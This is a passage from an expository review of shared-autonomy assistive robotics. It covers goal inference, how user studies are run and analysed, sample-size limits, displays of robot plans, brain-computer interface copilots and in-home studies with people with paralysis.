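### Using what the assistant does know

An assistant with good evidence about a person's goal has little reason to ignore that evidence. Du and colleagues suggested combining goal inference with empowerment, and in their grid world a switch to empowerment would have freed the person whose goal lay under a block. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a gradual version, in which the assistant gives more weight to keeping options open as it becomes less confident about the person's preferences.

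Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal in their sum by the assistant's current belief $b(g)$. If $\zeta$ were 1, the assistant would maximise $\sum_g b(g)\,C_g$, the expected chance that the person gets what they want, much as hindsight optimisation minimises an expected cost. The robot with the choice of doors would open the kitchen door if it gave the kitchen a probability above one half, and the other three doors if the probability was below one half. Their model also requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal, so unusual goals stay on the list even if their weights are low.

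## What users experience and how systems are tested

Researchers usually test a shared autonomy system by having people do a set task with and without its help, whether the system infers goals, blends commands or widens a person's options. They record how often people succeed, how long they take and how much they use the controls. Afterwards they ask participants how hard the task felt, how much control they felt they had and which version they preferred.

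### What each measure can miss

Researchers need to know what a user is trying to do to judge whether a trial succeeded, so they normally assign the goal. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020), people picked up objects with a robot arm, and a letter shown in a headset indicated which object to grasp next. Assigning goals excludes some of the situations that cause trouble at home, such as when people change their minds or want something that is not on the system's list of possible goals.

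Completion times can mislead when some attempts fail. Suppose ten people each finish a task in 40 seconds alone, but with help, five fail and the five most skilful finish in 25 seconds. If researchers average only the successful attempts, the help seems to save 15 seconds. A drop in joystick use is also ambiguous. People may push less because the help is good or because they have given up correcting it.

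The most common evaluation tool in Hagenow and colleagues' survey was NASA's Task Load Index. People use it to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Researchers often average the six ratings, which can hide a trade-off. If assistance lowers physical demand from 60 to 30 but raises frustration from 30 to 60, the average stays the same.

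Giving people a second task measures mental load more directly. In *Biomimetic versus arbitrary motor control strategies for bionic hand skill learning*, people stacked blocks with a bionic hand while doing arithmetic. The more the arithmetic slows the stacking, the more attention the hand needs. On the first day of training, the arithmetic disrupted people who used arbitrary control gestures more than people who used natural ones ($p = 0.019$). The difference between the groups changed significantly by the last day ($p = 0.003$), so a one-day study would have given a poor idea of how trained users compare.

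People can only rate their control based on what they notice. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's students did not realise that the robot had taken over, so their ratings could easily have been too high. Preferences also depend on the alternatives in the study. Someone who prefers assisted steering to a slow joystick might still prefer being fed by a caregiver to both.

### Comparing people with themselves

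Some people are much better with a joystick than others, so many small studies use a within-subjects design, in which each person tries every version. Suppose four people take 30, 45, 60 and 75 seconds alone, and 24, 40, 52 and 70 seconds with help. They save 6, 5, 8 and 5 seconds. The average saving of 6 seconds is small compared with the differences between people, but all four were faster with help, and by similar amounts. A paired t-test captures this consistency:

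$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average saving, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the savings and $n$ is the number of people. In this example $t$ is 8.5, which gives $p \approx 0.003$. If eight different people had produced the same times, four alone and four with help, $t$ would be only 0.44 and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The drawback is that people improve with practice. If everyone steers alone first, what they learn may be mistaken for an effect of the help. Belsare and colleagues therefore randomised the order of their three kinds of control. They told participants that the robot would sometimes help, but not when.

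Brooks and Szafir had everyone steer alone first and then try three levels of help in random order. Steering alone, people needed 89 control actions per successful grasp, compared with 44 with the strongest help. Practice probably explains little of that drop, because people still needed 85 with the weakest help, which on average came just as late in the session as the strongest help.

Randomising the order does not remove every carry-over effect. Someone who has just learned to wait for the arm may keep waiting after the researchers switch the help off.

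### What ten people can show

Of the 195 papers in Hagenow and colleagues' survey, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually meant an informal demonstration or no user study. Among studies with more than two, the median was 10 participants. Some of the small samples consisted of surgeons or other experts, who are hard to recruit. Most experiments took less than an hour.

Suppose the time that assistance saves varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. If the true average saving is 10 seconds, a within-subjects study of ten people has about an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$. If the average saving is 5 seconds, the chance is only 29%. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-second saving would require 34 people, and the same chance of detecting a 2-second saving would require about 200.

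A non-significant difference among ten people is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good. Significant results from small samples also tend to be exaggerated. In this example, the measured saving has to be about 7 seconds to reach significance, so if the true saving is 5 seconds, nearly every study that detects it will overestimate it. Testing many measures also makes false positives more likely. With ten independent measures and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%.

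A study with ten participants can reveal a common problem but will often miss a rarer one. If a fault affects one user in ten, there is a 35% chance that the study will include nobody affected by it. If the fault affects one in a hundred, the chance is 90%.

### The lack of a common benchmark

Researchers could learn more from small studies by combining them, but Hagenow and colleagues found that tasks, measures and study designs vary greatly. The field has no common benchmark, and the few benchmarks that exist mostly cover specialised areas.

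One of them, for reaching towards targets, uses Fitts's law. This is a finding from psychology that the time to reach a target rises steadily with

$$\log_2\frac{2D}{W}$$

where $D$ is the distance to the target and $W$ its width. Reaching a cup 5 cm wide from 40 cm away has a difficulty of 4, and doubling the cup's width lowers the difficulty to 3. This lets researchers compare systems that they tested at different distances. But a plain reaching test does not measure how well a system chooses between several cups.

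Assistive Gym offers simulated assistive tasks and ready-made policies to compare against. Simulation makes tests easy to repeat, but it requires a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiments showed how much results can depend on which simulated person is used.

Hagenow and colleagues suggest separate benchmarks for different benefits of shared autonomy. A benchmark for robots that save people's time could include a standard second task, while one for robot fleets could measure how many robots a person can manage and how well that person switches between them. Separate benchmarks seem more realistic than a single test for surgical tools, wheelchairs and drones.

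### Showing people the robot's plan

Brooks and Szafir tested whether people would accept more help if they could see what the robot was about to do. Their 27 participants wore augmented-reality headsets, which add virtual images to the real scene. One group saw no information about the robot's plan. Another saw a sphere around the object the system had identified as the goal. The third saw the sphere and virtual copies of the robot's hand along its planned path.

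Each person used blending weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99. The averages across the three were:

| Display | Share of the movement without input | Predictability (out of 5) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 33% | 2.22 | 63 |
| Goal | 39% | 2.26 | 65 |
| Goal and path | 58% | 3.15 | 77 |

Showing the goal alone made no significant difference, but showing the path as well significantly increased the time people left the controls alone ($p = 0.010$) and how predictable they found the robot ($p = 0.031$). A likely reason is that an arm sometimes has to move away from an object before it can grasp it, for example because a joint has reached its limit. The sphere shows people which object the arm is going to, but not why the arm is moving away from it.

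The differences in usability were not significant, but with only about nine people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 14 points.

Brooks and Szafir use the time people spend giving no input as a measure of how far they accept assistance. More acceptance is good only if the assistance is right, and the study did not test whether people with the display were quicker to stop a robot heading for the wrong object. Brooks and Szafir also note that seeing the robot's path might change the path people want to take. If so, the display would cause some of the agreement between person and robot.

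### A brain-computer interface with a copilot

Most participants in the studies described so far were able-bodied, although researchers most often name people with paralysis as the beneficiaries of their work. Some people with paralysis cannot use a joystick, but a brain-computer interface can turn their brain activity into commands. In *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, two people with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) moved objects with a robotic arm. Both succeeded more often with shared control than with brain signals alone, and the movements were less difficult.

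Jonathan Kao's group at UCLA tried a copilot with signals from an electrode cap, which requires no surgery but gives less reliable control than implants. Lee and colleagues' *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) describes tests with three participants who had no motor impairment and one man who was paralysed from the waist down. They first moved a cursor to one of eight targets and held it there for half a second. The paralysed man did almost four times as well with the copilot, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025).

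In the second task, they used a robot arm to move a block to a marked spot. The copilot used a camera to find the blocks and spots, and it picked up or put down a block automatically once the arm came within about 2.5 cm of the right place. These are the numbers of successful attempts:

| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First able-bodied participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
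| Second able-bodied participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third able-bodied participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The paralysed man's improvement was very unlikely to be luck. If the copilot had made no difference, there would have been a chance of only about 1 in 2,300 that all ten of his successes fell among the assisted attempts. But all 64 attempts were by one man, so they give little idea of how much other people would benefit.

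He also completed a longer task with four blocks in about six and a half minutes using the copilot, but could not complete it without the copilot, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

The selection of participants makes it even harder to generalise, because the results come from one of four people with spinal cord injuries who tried the system. The researchers tested two other people with paraplegia for a day, but did not continue because their attempted leg movements produced no clear signals. Lee and colleagues point out that these two might have succeeded with other mental commands. The fourth person learned to control the cursor but left for personal reasons.

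Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineering researcher, told Science Media Centre Spain that the tasks did not resemble daily activities. The man was also paralysed from the waist down, and people with this kind of paralysis can usually use their own arms, so he was not quite the kind of user who most needs a robotic arm.

Home tests have begun for another use of brain signals, producing speech. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) describes a man who used an implanted interface to speak at home.

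### Assistive robots at home

*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-day study with one man in his home. He was 39, had been paralysed for 19 years and had never used a robot at home. Fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes on each forearm recorded muscle signals when he tried to move his wrists, and he used these signals to control a one-armed wheeled robot.

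The researchers spent the first five days adapting the system to him. His right hand did not produce five gestures reliably, so they reduced the set to three. Over the next seven days he used the robot for tasks such as drinking, wiping his face and fetching an energy drink from the kitchen. He also chose one task himself, in which the robot held a tablet so he could photograph his aquarium.

He repeated the drinking task every day, and with direct control his time fell by about 33 seconds a day. A one-hour study would have missed most of this improvement. On the fourth day of that week, the researchers added automatic alignment with objects. This made his times in the drinking task more consistent: their standard deviation was 2.3 times higher with direct control. It did not make every task faster, because the camera views already let him line the arm up with nearby objects himself.

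Fetching the energy drink took 738 seconds with direct control and an average of 517 seconds with alignment and automatic navigation. This comparison is based on three attempts. Navigation became available only on the sixth day, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

The man also adapted to the assistance. In one trial the software misidentified a two-coloured cup as its lid, which slowed him down. Over later sessions he learned to get objects into the camera's view and to describe them more precisely, for example by asking for the "energy drink" instead of the "can", and the assistance then worked better. Some of this improvement would show up in the results as better software performance, even though it came from the user's learning.

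He rated the system's usability above average on all but one day, and the workload fell over the week. However, a researcher stayed nearby to stop the robot if necessary, and someone had to retrain the signal classifier about twice a day. In ordinary use, a caregiver might have to do that work, which would reduce the independence the robot provides.

*Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, 2026) tested a more specialised robot with more people. The user selects food with a switch, and the robot brings it to their mouth. Fifteen people with severe impairments in both arms used it for at least five meals in a week. Their average score for difficulty feeding themselves fell from 3.80 to 0.60.

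This is a large improvement, but it mostly shows that a feeding robot can feed people who struggle to feed themselves. The study did not compare the robot with another device or with a different division of control. The manufacturer ran the study and developed the difficulty scale, which nobody has validated. Nobody was harmed, but a study of 15 people has a 46% chance of missing a problem that affects one user in 20.

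### From students to people with paralysis

Findings about the structure of a task probably carry over well from able-bodied students to daily users. A system with the wrong list of goals will pull towards the wrong object whoever is steering. Mode switching also slows down anyone who has to do it. Herlant and colleagues saw this in their novices' results and heard the same complaint from daily users.

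The size of a benefit is harder to predict. Lee and colleagues' copilot raised success rates by 31 to 56 percentage points for the able-bodied participants, and by 31 points for the paralysed man, whose success rate without it was zero. Settings such as $\beta$ may not suit every user, or even the same user every day. After a night without sleep, the man in Yang and colleagues' study appeared to miss several cues during signal training.

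Preferences may carry over least well from students to people who need assistance, because the two groups have such different alternatives to the robot. A student who dislikes a robot arm can use their own hands. Someone who would otherwise wait for a caregiver might gladly accept a slow robot, or might care much more than a student about staying in control. Only studies with these users can show which is true.

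### Effects that take longer than an hour

Even studies that look beyond novices tend to do so on a small scale. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), 44 people tried an arm-worn robotic hand after 5 to 10 minutes of practice. Four users then practiced for longer, and one of them already had more than 30 hours of experience. Hagenow and colleagues expect some problems to disappear and new ones to emerge as people get used to a system, but there is little evidence yet about which ones.

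Some evidence of over-reliance comes from software, where the testers in Anthropic's experiment became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they saw more prompts. People may become similarly inattentive with a robot arm that is nearly always right. Researchers could test this in a task where mistakes are harmless, by having the arm choose the wrong object after weeks of correct choices and measuring how quickly people stop it.

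People who use assistance could plausibly lose skill too, but these robot studies did not test for it. The man in Yang and colleagues' study kept getting faster with direct control during the week when he also used assistance. But he practised direct control every day, so his results cannot show what happens to someone who always has help. A proper test would switch the assistance off after several months and compare its users with people who had practised without it. Losing skill could be dangerous for a surgeon who must take over when a machine fails, but it may matter less to someone who could never do the task comfortably without help.

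Assistance might also change what people choose to do. Hagenow and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes coffee well and tea badly, whose user gradually settles for coffee. This is conjecture, but it could happen if the robot saves more effort on coffee than on tea. Suppose someone values tea at 10 and coffee at 9, and subtracts 5 for the effort of making either one without help. They choose tea, for a net value of 5. If the robot reduces the effort to 1 for coffee and 4 for tea, the net values become 8 for coffee and 6 for tea, so they switch.

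The person is better off than before, even though they still prefer tea. But a system that learns from their choices could wrongly infer that they prefer coffee and get even better at making it. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow people for months and occasionally offer both drinks when they take equal effort to get.

More data may not settle who is responsible for an accident. In Yang and colleagues' study, the robot's arm once touched the man's torso without injuring him, which they describe as a teleoperation error. But their collision software covered only the robot's base, leaving the user to watch the arm through the cameras, so the contact was partly a result of how they had divided the work.

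Blending makes it even harder to assign blame. In Trautman's pillar example, the person and the system each steer along a safe route, but the average of their commands causes a collision. A record of both commands and the blending weight would show how the crash happened. Deciding who was responsible would also require judging whether the person could have noticed the problem and stopped in time, and whether the designer should have relied on them to do so.
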